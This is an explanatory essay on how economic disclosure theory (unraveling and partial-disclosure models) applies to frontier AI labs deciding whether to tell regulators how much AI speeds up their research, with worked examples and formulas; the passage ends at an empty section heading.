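# Voluntary disclosure of AI research acceleration: when silence signals bad news and when it does not

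## What is an acceleration claim, and to whom is it bad news?

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, use those models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and increasingly carry out whole research tasks, so a lab may progress faster than it would with human work alone. An acceleration claim is a statement about how much AI speeds up a lab's progress. The evidence for it is mostly inside the lab, in test scores, activity logs, staff surveys and records of computing use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts by acknowledging that outsiders cannot see what happens there.

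Economists have a classic argument, called unraveling, that an audience should assume the worst when someone withholds checkable information, so that person gains nothing by staying silent. Whether this argument works for acceleration depends first on which figure the lab is withholding and who would dislike hearing it.

### Uplift, share of work automated, acceleration factor

People regularly mix up three figures. Uplift is how much faster AI makes an individual researcher or engineer at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a useful picture: a tenfold uplift is like putting each researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. (That is worth a good deal more than giving each of them nine colleagues, since a team of ten never gets ten times as much done.)

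Most uplift figures come from surveys, and they depend heavily on the question. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed people on how AI tools affected their work. The median answer was 3x for speed, but only 1.4x to 2x for the value of the work. Someone who writes three reports in the time of one has tripled their speed but barely increased the value of their work if two of the reports were hardly worth writing. The same respondents put their gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. METR tentatively doubted whether even the value figures were right.

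The share of work automated is the fraction of a lab's research and development that AI does. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported one such figure from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* has a more striking one in its headline. Neither figure shows how much faster the work goes. Suppose AI took over 26% of a team's work and did it instantly. The other 74% would take as long as before, so the team would finish about 1.35 times faster. Something like this happened with Anthropic's code, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the next slowest part sets the pace. A share can also mislead in the other direction, because some of the work AI now does is work nobody would have bothered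 with before.

The acceleration factor is how many times faster a lab's AI capabilities improve than they did before AI contributed much to the research. At a factor of 2.0, a lab makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic at roughly 2.0. Governments have more reason to care about this figure than any other, but it is hard to measure because it requires a way to measure capabilities and a baseline from before AI helped.

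Labs themselves distinguish faster research work from faster overall progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who contribute code faster and run more experiments, but warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with those numbers because research has many possible bottlenecks. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose separate metrics for the extent of automation and the pace of AI progress, and advise reading them together because each is an imperfect measure.

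### How a ninefold uplift becomes a doubling

Most of the gap between uplift and the acceleration factor comes from computing power, or compute. A calculation using illustrative numbers from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows how large the gap can be. Each year, a lab triples its training compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Every researcher then gets an uplift of 9, while compute still only triples each year.

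Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, and combines them with a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) in which output rises with the square root of each. Nine times the labour on the same chips then yields √9, or 3, times the rate of algorithmic progress. The lab used to get one threefold improvement a year and now gets three, for a total yearly improvement of 27 times (3 × 3 × 3).

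Training compute, meanwhile, still only triples. The year's total gain is 27 × 3 = 81, which is 9 × 9, or two ordinary years of progress. So an uplift of 9 has become an acceleration factor of 2.0. With these growth rates the general rule is that the acceleration factor equals (1 + √uplift) / 2:

| Uplift per researcher | Speed of algorithmic progress | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
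| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress, which would require algorithmic progress to go perhaps two to three times as fast, and that takes an uplift of about 4 to 9. A lab that moves faster also uses up its easy ideas faster, while its human workforce grows at roughly the old rate, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimates an uplift of maybe 10, but calls the number very uncertain. It is consistent with informal reports of about 12x from Anthropic staff, though METR's survey gives reason to be cautious about people's estimates of their own speed.

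The exact weights in the formula matter much less than whether compute for experiments stayed on its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, so tripling algorithmic progress takes an uplift of about 7.4 instead of 9. If the lab also tripled its compute for experiments relative to the earlier trend, an uplift of 3 would be enough. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and that after counting this extra compute, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

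So the same doubling of progress is compatible with an uplift of 3 or of 10, and an outsider cannot get from one figure to the other without knowing how the lab uses its chips. (Compute allocation is in fact one of the three measurements that Anthropic proposes labs should share. The other two are how much of the research AI performs and how well staff oversee AI agents. The acceleration factor is not on the list.)

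### Anthropic's threshold

An acceleration threshold is the level of acceleration at which a policy or rule requires extra safeguards. Anthropic's policy has one, with two alternative triggers. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second, termed "dramatic acceleration" in the policy, has two conditions.

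Condition (a) requires the company to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities, compared with "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress" that it has seen "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". Condition (b) requires it to be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation" of research or engineering, rather than to extra staff, extra compute or a general rise in productivity, so that the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

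In the policy, "extended" means at least three model generations, so a brief burst in the past doesn't raise the bar. Expecting a doubling is enough, so the company can cross the threshold before any measurement shows the speedup. The causal link need only be plausible. A footnote also makes the distinction described above, between doubling researchers' productivity and doubling the rate of progress.

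The acceleration factor compares a lab's current pace of progress with its historical pace. Suppose good ideas were running out and progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI kept it level. One could fairly say that AI was doubling the lab's progress, but the acceleration factor would be 1.0. Anthropic says in the notes to its July 2026 revision that it would not count this case as acceleration, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel the speedup from AI.

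Anthropic's February 2026 definition referred to compressing two years of progress into one. The company tightened the definition in April after readers pointed out that it was unclear, then revised it again in July, conceding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

### Who would rather the figure were low

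Crossing the threshold brings extra work and possible delays even under a voluntary policy. At that stage, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research projects, keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development work, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. If the company were clearly ahead of every competitor with a model this capable, the policy would have it delay development until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. A regulator with legal powers could demand more, including from labs that have made no such promises.

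Chan and colleagues point out that faster AI research could produce dangerous capabilities, including ones relevant to weapons of mass destruction, before defences against them are ready. Safety research may not speed up as much, because safety is harder to measure than capability and so harder to automate. Retraining workers and writing sensible rules take years however fast the models improve. Lab staff may also lose track of what their AI systems are doing when they have more output to check and less time to check it. Governments might respond with reporting requirements, minimum levels of human involvement in AI research, or thresholds that they adjust to the actual pace of research.

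Chan and colleagues also list benefits that acceleration would bring sooner, and leave open whether its net effect is good. But a regulator that worries about the risks will act more strictly the higher it believes the acceleration factor to be, so a lab that wants fewer restrictions would prefer the regulator to believe the factor is low. "Bad news" here means information that makes the audience treat the lab worse. The same figure might be good news to an investor, who may expect better products sooner.

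### The parts of a disclosure game

Economists call a situation like this a disclosure game. One party, the lab, has private information: it knows its acceleration factor and the regulator does not. The lab either publishes evidence or keeps quiet, and the regulator then forms an estimate and acts on it. In the simplest version disclosure is verifiable, which means that the regulator can check whatever the lab publishes. The lab may stay silent or be vague, but it cannot lie. (For a quantity as hard to pin down as acceleration, that is a generous assumption.)

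Before the lab does anything, the regulator has a prior belief about which values are possible and how likely each one is. Updating means revising that belief in response to new evidence, which can include silence. For example, a house buyer who receives a surveyor's reports on the roof and wiring, but none on the foundations, learns something about the house from the missing report.

How much the buyer has learned depends on what sellers with sound foundations usually do, so we need the concept of equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which the lab's decision to publish or not is the best one for it, given how the regulator will read that decision, and the regulator's reading is right on average, given how labs actually decide. If labs' behaviour kept proving a reading wrong, the regulator would eventually change it and labs would adjust in turn, with the adjustments stopping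 only at an equilibrium.

Suppose the regulator knows that a lab's acceleration factor lies between 1.0 and 3.0, and thinks every value in that range equally likely. (These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured such a distribution.) The regulator's estimate is the average of the values it still considers possible, which is 2.0 before it hears anything. Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling, so the regulator initially sees a 50% chance that the lab is past it. If the regulator learned only that the factor was above 2.0, its estimate would rise to 2.5. If it learned instead that the factor was below 1.5, its estimate would fall to 1.25.

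For now, the lab cares only about keeping the regulator's estimate as low as possible. It has no investors to impress and no secrets to protect from rivals, and publishing is free. Publishing lowers the estimate from 2.0 to 1.2 for a lab at 1.2 but raises it to 2.8 for a lab at 2.8, which would much rather leave it at 2.0. Whether that lab can do so by staying silent depends on the estimate the regulator forms when a lab doesn't publish.

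## Why should silence give a lab away?

Suppose a regulator is dealing with one of five labs, whose acceleration factors are 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. Each lab is equally likely, and the regulator cannot tell which one it is dealing with. As before, publishing is free, labs cannot lie, and every lab wants the regulator's estimate of its factor to be low.

If all five labs stayed silent, silence would carry no information and the regulator would estimate each lab at the average, 2.0. The labs at 1.0 and 1.5 could lower that estimate by publishing their true figures, so they publish. The regulator can work this out, so it knows that a silent lab must be at 2.0, 2.5 or 3.0 and estimates 2.5. The lab at 2.0 had no reason to publish while silence meant 2.0, but now silence makes it look faster than it is, so it publishes too. The lab at 2.5 then publishes for the same reason.

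| Labs still silent | Regulator's estimate of a silent lab | Labs that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 and 1.5 |
| 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2.5, 3.0 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | none |

Only the fastest lab remains, and the regulator will estimate 3.0 whether or not it publishes. These rounds are steps in an argument and need not take any time. A lab at 2.5 that thinks the argument through will publish on the first day.

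The slow labs publish out of self-interest, and this hurts the fast labs. Compared with universal silence, the estimates for the labs at 1.0 and 1.5 fall by 1.0 and 0.5, while those for the labs at 2.5 and 3.0 rise by 0.5 and 1.0. The average over all five is 2.0 in both cases. Smith makes the same point about share prices in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*: disclosure doesn't change the price on average, so if it costs anything, a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. The five labs could agree on silence before any of them had measured its factor and lose nothing on average, but the agreement would collapse once the slow labs saw their figures.

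With a continuous range the argument takes infinitely many rounds, but it ends up in the same place. If every value between 1.0 and 3.0 is equally likely, the estimate of a silent lab goes from 2.0 to 2.5, 2.75, 2.875 and so on, halving its distance from 3.0 each time. (Jiang, in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, runs the mirror image of this for a firm that wants to look valuable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the market values a silent firm at 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8.)

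### The proof

The result does not depend on the example's equal spacing or equal odds. Suppose that in some equilibrium two or more labs with different factors stay silent. The regulator estimates each one's factor as the group's average, weighted by likelihood. An average of different numbers is always higher than the lowest of them, so the slowest lab in the group gets an estimate above its true factor. That lab would publish to bring the estimate down to the truth, which means this cannot be an equilibrium.

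When the acceleration factor can take any value in a range, labs stay silent if theirs is above some withholding cutoff *c*. A lab at the cutoff must do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so *c* must equal the average of all the values above it. If every value from 1.0 to 3.0 is equally likely, that average is (*c* + 3) / 2, which equals *c* only when *c* is 3.

This rules out every equilibrium in which silence hides anything. It remains to show that full disclosure is an equilibrium. If every lab publishes, the regulator never sees a silent one, so labs' behaviour doesn't determine how it should interpret silence. Smith's proof has the regulator assume that a silent lab has the worst possible value, so no lab gains by staying silent. This assumption is reasonable because only a lab with the worst value loses nothing by being taken for the worst.

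If the regulator ignores everything that labs publish, labs have no reason to publish anything informative, and the regulator has nothing worth reading. This is also an equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) excludes it by requiring the audience to act in its own interest on any report it might receive, including reports it doesn't expect. A regulator with proof that a lab is at 1.0 therefore cannot keep treating it as if it were at 2.0.

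### How economists arrived at the result

In 1970 George Akerlof described markets, such as the one for used cars, in which sellers know more than buyers. If buyers offer only an average price, owners of good cars keep them, and trade suffers. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* recalls that it therefore came as a surprise that the same gap in knowledge might do no harm if sellers could disclose for free and could not lie.

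*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) credits the word "unraveling" to Kip Viscusi, who used it in 1978 in an example about labour markets. *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) studied disclosure by companies that offer to buy another company's shares. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) generalised that result to sellers of any product.

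Grossman thought it fairly obvious that competing sellers would disclose, since good sellers want to set themselves apart from bad ones. More surprisingly, a monopolist would also disclose everything, even with a poor product, because buyers are suspicious of silence whether or not the seller has rivals. Buyers don't need any experience of the seller either, because they can work out what silence means from the seller's motives alone. Both points matter for AI, where a regulator may be dealing with a few labs, none of which has published an acceleration factor before.

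Grossman also covered vague statements, using the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. A seller who labels it "at least six apples" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Similarly, if a lab announced that its acceleration factor was no higher than 2.5, the regulator should conclude that it was 2.5. In this sceptical inference, the audience assumes the worst value consistent with the lab's silence or vague statement, so the lab gains nothing by being vague.

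At about the same time, Milgrom put the argument into a general model of persuasion and gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as one example. The informed party can have many pieces of data and may report or conceal any of them. In equilibrium it reveals everything that bears on the decision, because the audience adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested the common belief that the truth comes out when opposing parties argue their cases. They found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may get all the information even without competition between them. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, although it can help if the parties' interests conflict sharply. A regulator that interprets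 silence correctly might therefore need only the lab's own evidence, but one that misinterprets it could not count on rival labs to correct the mistake.

### Claims that nobody can check

The argument so far depends on the lab being unable to lie. Suppose instead that it can claim any acceleration factor it likes and the regulator cannot check. If claiming 1.0 produced a lower estimate than claiming 3.0, all five labs would claim 1.0. Because they would all make the same claim, the regulator's estimate would go back to 2.0.

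The same holds for anything else a lab might say. If one statement earned a lower estimate than the others, every lab would make it, so in equilibrium silence and all statements must earn the same estimate. This hurts the lab at 1.0, which is telling the truth, because a lab at 3.0 can say exactly the same words. Economists call a statement cheap talk when it can't be checked and making it carries no penalty. Cheap talk brings no unraveling when every speaker wants to push the estimate the same way.

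Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. No patient can verify this, partly because nobody has defined "best". A lab that says its research is going "much faster" thanks to AI has the same problem. Even if the lab is sincere, nobody can check the claim without a definition and a baseline.

Warranties offer a way round this. A carmaker may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but everyone can see later whether it breaks down, so the carmaker can promise to pay if it does. In Grossman's model, buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than a full warranty has a bad product, so every seller offers a full one. A lab could in principle similarly accept a penalty if its models later improved faster than it had said they would. But they might improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI's share of the research, such as a large purchase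 of chips, so the penalty would be at best a rough guide to that share.

### What the proof needs

Removing any one of six conditions can stop the unraveling, and acceleration puts pressure on each of them.

- The regulator knows that the lab has a figure. Otherwise a lab with bad news can pass for one with nothing to publish, and acceleration is hard enough to measure that a lab could plausibly lack a figure.
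- The regulator can check what the lab publishes. Outsiders usually lack the internal records and the agreed baseline that this would take.
- Publishing is free. If it hurt a lab as much as a rise of 0.3 in the estimate, the lab at 2.5 would rather accept an estimate of 2.75 and stay silent alongside the lab at 3.0. Evidence about acceleration could be costly to publish because it may show rivals how a lab does its research.
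- The regulator knows which way the lab's interest runs. A lab that wants regulators to believe its factor is low may also want investors to believe it is high.
- The regulator draws the sceptical inference. If it stopped reasoning after one round it would read silence as 2.5, and the lab at 3.0 would look half a point slower than it is. Officials who rarely see acceleration figures may not find a missing one suspicious.
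- The regulator's response varies smoothly with its estimate, so that any lower estimate means better treatment. If it acted only on estimates above 2.2, it would leave all five labs alone after complete silence, and none would gain by publishing. Acceleration thresholds, including Anthropic's, create just this kind of step.

Dranove and Jin's longer list of assumptions, written for product markets, includes two more that fit AI labs poorly. One is that quality has a single, well-defined dimension. But a lab can report uplift, the share of work automated or the acceleration factor, and a regulator that hasn't decided which it wants will struggle to say what the lab has left out.

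The other is that the audience already knows the range of possible values and how likely they are. Dranove and Jin mention cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful, because disclosure could put buyers off the whole industry. Likewise, if a regulator believed that no lab's factor was above 1.2, a lab at 1.5 would only hurt itself by publishing, even if 1.5 compared well with other labs' factors.

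To know the range, the audience must also know its upper limit. The ceiling in the five-lab example is 3.0, so an audience that assumes the worst assumes 3.0. Milgrom notes that the basic model has no equilibrium of the required kind if there is no worst value to assume. Nobody has established a ceiling for acceleration, so a regulator that tried to be as sceptical as possible would have to choose one itself.

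### How far the result extends

Grossman and Milgrom both assumed that every informed party wants to push the audience's belief in the same direction. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) summarises later work that relaxed this assumption. Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) looked for broader conditions on preferences under which informed parties reveal everything in every equilibrium. Seidmann and Winter (1997) asked when a fully revealing equilibrium exists in a general game between one informed party and one audience. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) asked the same question for groups whose members share evidence and then each choose an action.

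The last two papers both use what economists call a worst-case type. Every statement, including silence, must have one, meaning a type that nobody who could make the statement would want to be mistaken for. If the audience assumes the statement comes from that type, everyone else prefers to reveal the truth. Among the five labs, the worst-case type for silence is the lab at 3.0.

In some cases, no interpretation of silence would make every lab publish. Suppose a lab at 1.0 wants to pass for a 3.0 to attract investors, a lab at 3.0 wants to pass for a 1.0 to placate regulators, and both audiences share one estimate for a silent lab. If that estimate is 1.0, the fast lab stays silent, and if it is 3.0, the slow lab does.

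Ali and colleagues study situations in which nobody gains by revealing everything. If a shopper proves to a monopolist exactly how much a product is worth to her, the monopolist will charge her that much. The usual argument doesn't apply here, because it depends on someone in every silent group gaining by disclosure. Full disclosure is still possible, but so are partial disclosure and none. Labs would be in the shopper's position if a regulator used their figures to impose the heaviest restrictions each could bear. But if the regulator is more lenient with slower labs, the slowest lab in any silent group gains by disclosing, and the usual argument applies.

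A different weakness appears when the audience has some information of its own. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) considers a seller whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller cannot prove its exact quality, only that it exceeds 0.4. Buyers also receive a rough private hint, which is more likely to be favourable the better the seller is. At quality 0.4, it is favourable 40% of the time. If no seller discloses, buyers estimate quality at 2/3 after a favourable hint and 1/3 after an unfavourable one, so a seller at 0.4 receives an average estimate of about 0.47.

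If buyers suspect that any seller who shows the certificate barely met its standard, disclosing brings an estimate of 0.4, lower than the 0.47 this seller would get by staying silent. Better sellers would lose even more by disclosing, because they can rely on more favourable hints. So they all withhold the good news. Harbaugh and To show that this can happen however weak the private hints are, if the certificate's standard is low enough.

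This matters for labs because regulators do have hints about them, from the dates of model releases or from conversations with staff. A lab that could prove only that its factor was below some generous limit might hesitate to say so, for fear of seeming to have barely passed. But Harbaugh and To also find that full unraveling is again the only equilibrium when standards are sufficiently fine. The theorem therefore applies more reliably to labs that can prove precise figures than to labs that can only show a certificate.

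### The argument against disclosure laws

If sellers disclose everything voluntarily, a law that forces them to seems pointless. Grossman drew this conclusion for cases where disclosure is free, and argued that such a law could do harm. US securities law requires a company issuing new shares to disclose all the facts that matter to a buyer. If something later goes wrong, buyers can sue, claiming the company left something out. Companies therefore protect themselves by disclosing enormous amounts, much of it irrelevant, and buyers have to dig for the facts they need. For cases where disclosure is costly, Grossman warned readers to treat the policy conclusion "with extreme caution". Dranove and Jin add that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many markets, which they find unsurprising given how strong the theory's assumptions are.

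Even under those assumptions, the argument removes the need only for laws that require disclosure, which Grossman distinguishes from laws against lying. Someone still has to be able to catch and punish false acceleration figures. Otherwise labs could publish any figure they liked, and neither a published figure nor silence would be informative.

Grossman also points out that a buyer who cares about a few specific facts can ask for them. Disclosure laws look more useful when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects in a house. A regulator that wants to know a lab's acceleration factor can ask directly and treat a refusal as bad news. But the lab might reply that it has never worked the figure out. The theorem assumes that sellers always know their own quality, so the regulator can't use it to interpret that answer.

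## What changes if the regulator cannot tell whether a lab has a figure?

A lab can prove that its acceleration factor is 1.4 by publishing the evidence, but it cannot prove that it has no evidence. An honest lab without a figure would say that it had never calculated one, and a lab hiding a factor of 2.8 would say the same thing.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Since releasing it would not harm the business, the unraveling argument implies that managers should disclose everything. Dye gave two theories of why they don't. The better known is that investors can't be sure the manager has anything to disclose. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment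 of Managers*, developed this theory and found that it leads to partial disclosure, in which managers release good news and withhold bad news.

An informed lab here is one that has a checkable figure for its own acceleration. The informed probability, *p*, is the probability the regulator assigns to a lab being informed. Smith points out that the same model covers managers who know something but can't credibly convey it, so a lab with a rough guess that no outsider could verify counts as uninformed.

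### Ten labs, five of them with a figure

Suppose there are now two labs at each of the five acceleration factors from before (1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0). One lab in each pair has measured its factor and the other hasn't, so *p* is 0.5. The regulator knows these proportions but not which labs have figures.

If all five informed labs published, only the five uninformed labs would be silent, and the regulator would estimate each of them at their average, 2.0. But the informed labs at 2.5 and 3.0 would then do better by staying silent. Once they do, the seven silent labs' factors total 15.5, so the estimate rises to 2.21. The informed lab at 2.0 still publishes, because 2.0 is better for it than 2.21. The labs at 2.5 and 3.0 still prefer 2.21 to their true figures, so no lab has a reason to change its choice.

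When every lab had a figure, the lab at 2.5 ended up publishing. Now it can stay silent, because five labs with nothing to report lower the average among silent labs. Those five labs are worse off, because the regulator treats them as 2.21 when their average factor is 2.0, and they have no figure to publish that would correct it.

### Where the cutoff falls

If the factor can take any value from 1.0 to 3.0, all equally likely, there is again a cutoff *c* above which informed labs withhold their figures. The regulator assigns every silent lab the same estimate, so if a lab at 2.4 prefers silence, every informed lab with a higher factor does too.

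The cutoff can't be 3.0, because only uninformed labs would be silent, the regulator would estimate their speed at 2.0, and a lab at 2.9 would prefer to stay silent too. It can't be 2.0 or lower either. The silent group would then combine uninformed labs averaging 2.0 with informed labs averaging more than 2.0, so the regulator's estimate would be above 2.0 and a lab at the cutoff would rather publish. Smith's lecture proves, for a firm that wants to look valuable, that exactly one cutoff works and that it is always worse than the average.

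To find it, rescale the acceleration factor *x* as *s* = (*x* − 1) / 2, so that 1.0 becomes 0, 2.0 becomes 0.5 and 3.0 becomes 1. Let *s* from here on be the position of the cutoff on this scale. Two groups are silent:

- uninformed labs, a share 1 − *p* of all labs, with an average of 1/2
- informed labs above the cutoff, a share *p*(1 − *s*) of all labs, with an average of (1 + *s*) / 2

Weighting each average by the size of its group gives the regulator's estimate of a silent lab:

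estimate = (1 − *ps*²) / (2(1 − *ps*))

As before, the estimate must equal the cutoff itself, *s*. Multiplying out leaves *ps*² − 2*s* + 1 = 0. One of the two solutions is greater than 1, outside the range. The other is the cutoff:

*s* = (1 − √(1 − *p*)) / *p*

At *p* = 0.5 this comes to 0.586, which corresponds to an acceleration factor of 2.17. Informed labs with a factor below 2.17 publish it, those with a higher factor stay silent, and the regulator estimates every silent lab's factor at 2.17.

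Jung and Kwon's equation works for any distribution. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, restate it as a balance between two expected amounts. For labs, this means the regulator's total overestimate of those with no figure equals its total underestimate of those hiding one. At *p* = 0.5, half of all labs have no figure, and the regulator overestimates them by 0.17 on average. Another 21% of all labs are hiding a figure, and the regulator underestimates them by 0.41 on average. Multiplying each share by its average error gives about 0.086 in both cases. The labs that hide a figure therefore gain as much in total as the labs without one lose, and the regulator's estimate is right on average for the silent group but wrong for nearly every lab in it.

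### How much a little doubt hides

The table gives the results for several values of *p*. The last column is the chance that a silent lab is past Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, compared with 50% beforehand.

| Informed probability | Cutoff (and estimate of a silent lab) | Informed labs that withhold | Silent labs that are hiding a figure | Chance that a silent lab is past 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
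| 0.25 | 2.07 | 46% | 13% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 41% | 29% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 2.33 | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 2.52 | 24% | 68% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 2.82 | 9% | 90% | 95% |

Silence is worse than average news in every row, but in none of them can the regulator use it to identify the fastest labs, which it would most like to find. At *p* = 0.9 the regulator is fairly sure that a silent lab is hiding a figure, yet it still estimates 2.52 for a silent lab whose figure is 3.0.

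A small amount of doubt leads to a disproportionate amount of withholding. If the regulator is 99% sure that each lab has a figure, 9% of informed labs still withhold. The formula for the cutoff can also be written as *s* = 1 / (1 + √(1 − *p*)), so when the regulator's doubt (1 − *p*) is small, the share of informed labs that withhold is roughly the square root of that doubt. To halve that share, the regulator has to cut its doubt to about a quarter of what it was.

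By contrast, labs that really have no figure are worse off as *p* rises. The regulator overestimates their acceleration by 0.07 on average at *p* = 0.25, and by 0.82 at *p* = 0.99. A regulator that is almost certain every lab has measured its acceleration will therefore greatly overestimate it for the few that haven't.

Smith also mentions that the regulator's estimate of a silent lab is higher in equilibrium than under any other choice by informed labs of what to hide. At *p* = 0.5, the estimate would be 2.11 if they hid every figure above 1.5 and 2.15 if they hid only figures above 2.5, compared with 2.17 in equilibrium, when each lab acts in its own interest. So if a rule applied only when the estimate exceeded 2.2, silence alone could never trigger it at *p* = 0.5, whatever the labs were hiding. The informed probability would have to be above about 0.56, or above 0.89 for a rule set at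 2.5.

The calculation also works in reverse. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski observe that how likely investors think it is that a silent manager is informed can be inferred from the share price after the silence. Similarly, an official who assigns silent labs a value of 2.5 is acting as if 89% of labs have a figure, and can be asked whether that belief is sensible.

The question may be hard to answer. Dye assumes that the audience knows *p* but, as Gietzmann and Ostaszewski complain, doesn't explain how. Smith thinks the model suits drug companies better than earnings guidance, because outsiders can't observe when trial results arrive, whereas a firm is unlikely to lack useful information about its own earnings. Whether research acceleration is more like trial results or earnings depends on what labs measure.

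The regulator no longer needs to assume a maximum possible acceleration, as it did in the original unraveling argument. Some silent labs have no figure to disclose, so the regulator can link silence to an average acceleration instead of the worst case. Smith solves the model for a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, and finds that the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on the mean or the variance. The same is true when all values in a range are equally likely. If the range were 1.0 to 5.0 instead of 1.0 to 3.0, the cutoff at *p* = 0.5 would move to 3.34, but 41% of informed labs would still withhold. A regulator can therefore know how much withholding to expect without knowing how fast the fastest labs are, though it needs some view of the range to estimate a silent lab's acceleration.

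### When the regulator hears something from elsewhere

So far we have assumed that the regulator learns only what labs choose to publish. In practice, it may also hear from evaluators, former employees or other governments, which changes what it can infer from a lab's silence.

Suppose *p* is 0.5, a lab has been silent, and an outside evaluator then proves that its factor is at least 2.0. An uninformed lab would now average 2.5 instead of 2.0, and the estimate of a silent lab jumps from 2.17 to 2.59. A lab with a figure of 2.4, which was quite content at 2.17, now publishes to show that things are not as bad as the regulator fears. Jung and Kwon noticed what this gives away: a firm that answers bad news in this way reveals that it had been withholding. (A regulator might want to check the date on the evidence, in case the lab had only just obtained it.)

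News in the other direction makes labs disclose less. If the evaluator had shown that the factor was at most 2.0, the cutoff for the same *p* would drop to 1.59. A lab that later measured a factor of 1.8 would withhold the figure, though it would have published it before the news.

Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, built a dynamic model of this to explain why companies' bad announcements tend to cluster and their good ones don't. They found that bad market news can trigger immediate disclosures while good news slows them down, but only if firms could have disclosed before the news arrived. In the running example, if labs could publish only after the evaluator's report, the report would move the possible factors and the cutoff together, and 59% of informed labs would publish whether the report was good or bad. If labs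 could publish earlier, every informed lab with a factor below 2.17 would already have done so. A bad report would then lead those between 2.17 and 2.59 to publish, while a good report would add no disclosures, because every informed lab willing to publish after it would already have published.

A regulator should therefore be careful not to mistake a sudden run of disclosures after an alarming report for new openness. The labs now disclosing preferred silence until the report made it worse for them than disclosure, and the fastest labs have still not disclosed.

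The regulator may also get news about whether a lab has a figure at all. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye lets each investor find out with some probability whether the firm has received information, and shows that the firm withholds less as this probability rises. For the labs, suppose that *p* is 0.5 and the regulator has an even chance of discovering whether a silent lab is informed. If it discovers that the lab has a figure, it estimates the lab's factor as the average among all the labs that hide theirs. The cutoff then rises from 2.17 to 2.44, and the share of informed labs that withhold falls from 41% to 28%, even though the regulator can learn only that a silent lab has a figure, not what the figure is.

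Rumours that may be false make a lab's disclosure harder to predict than proof does. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) studies a manager who must decide whether to disclose without knowing what an outside source will report, when the report may be real or fake. It assumes that the news is more likely to be accurate if the manager is informed, which seems plausible for leaks, since a real leak requires the lab to have a figure. The model has two cutoffs instead of one, and between them the manager discloses only some of the time. Even a regulator that fully understood the lab's motives could not be certain whether a lab with a figure in that range would disclose it.

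### Waiting as a way of withholding

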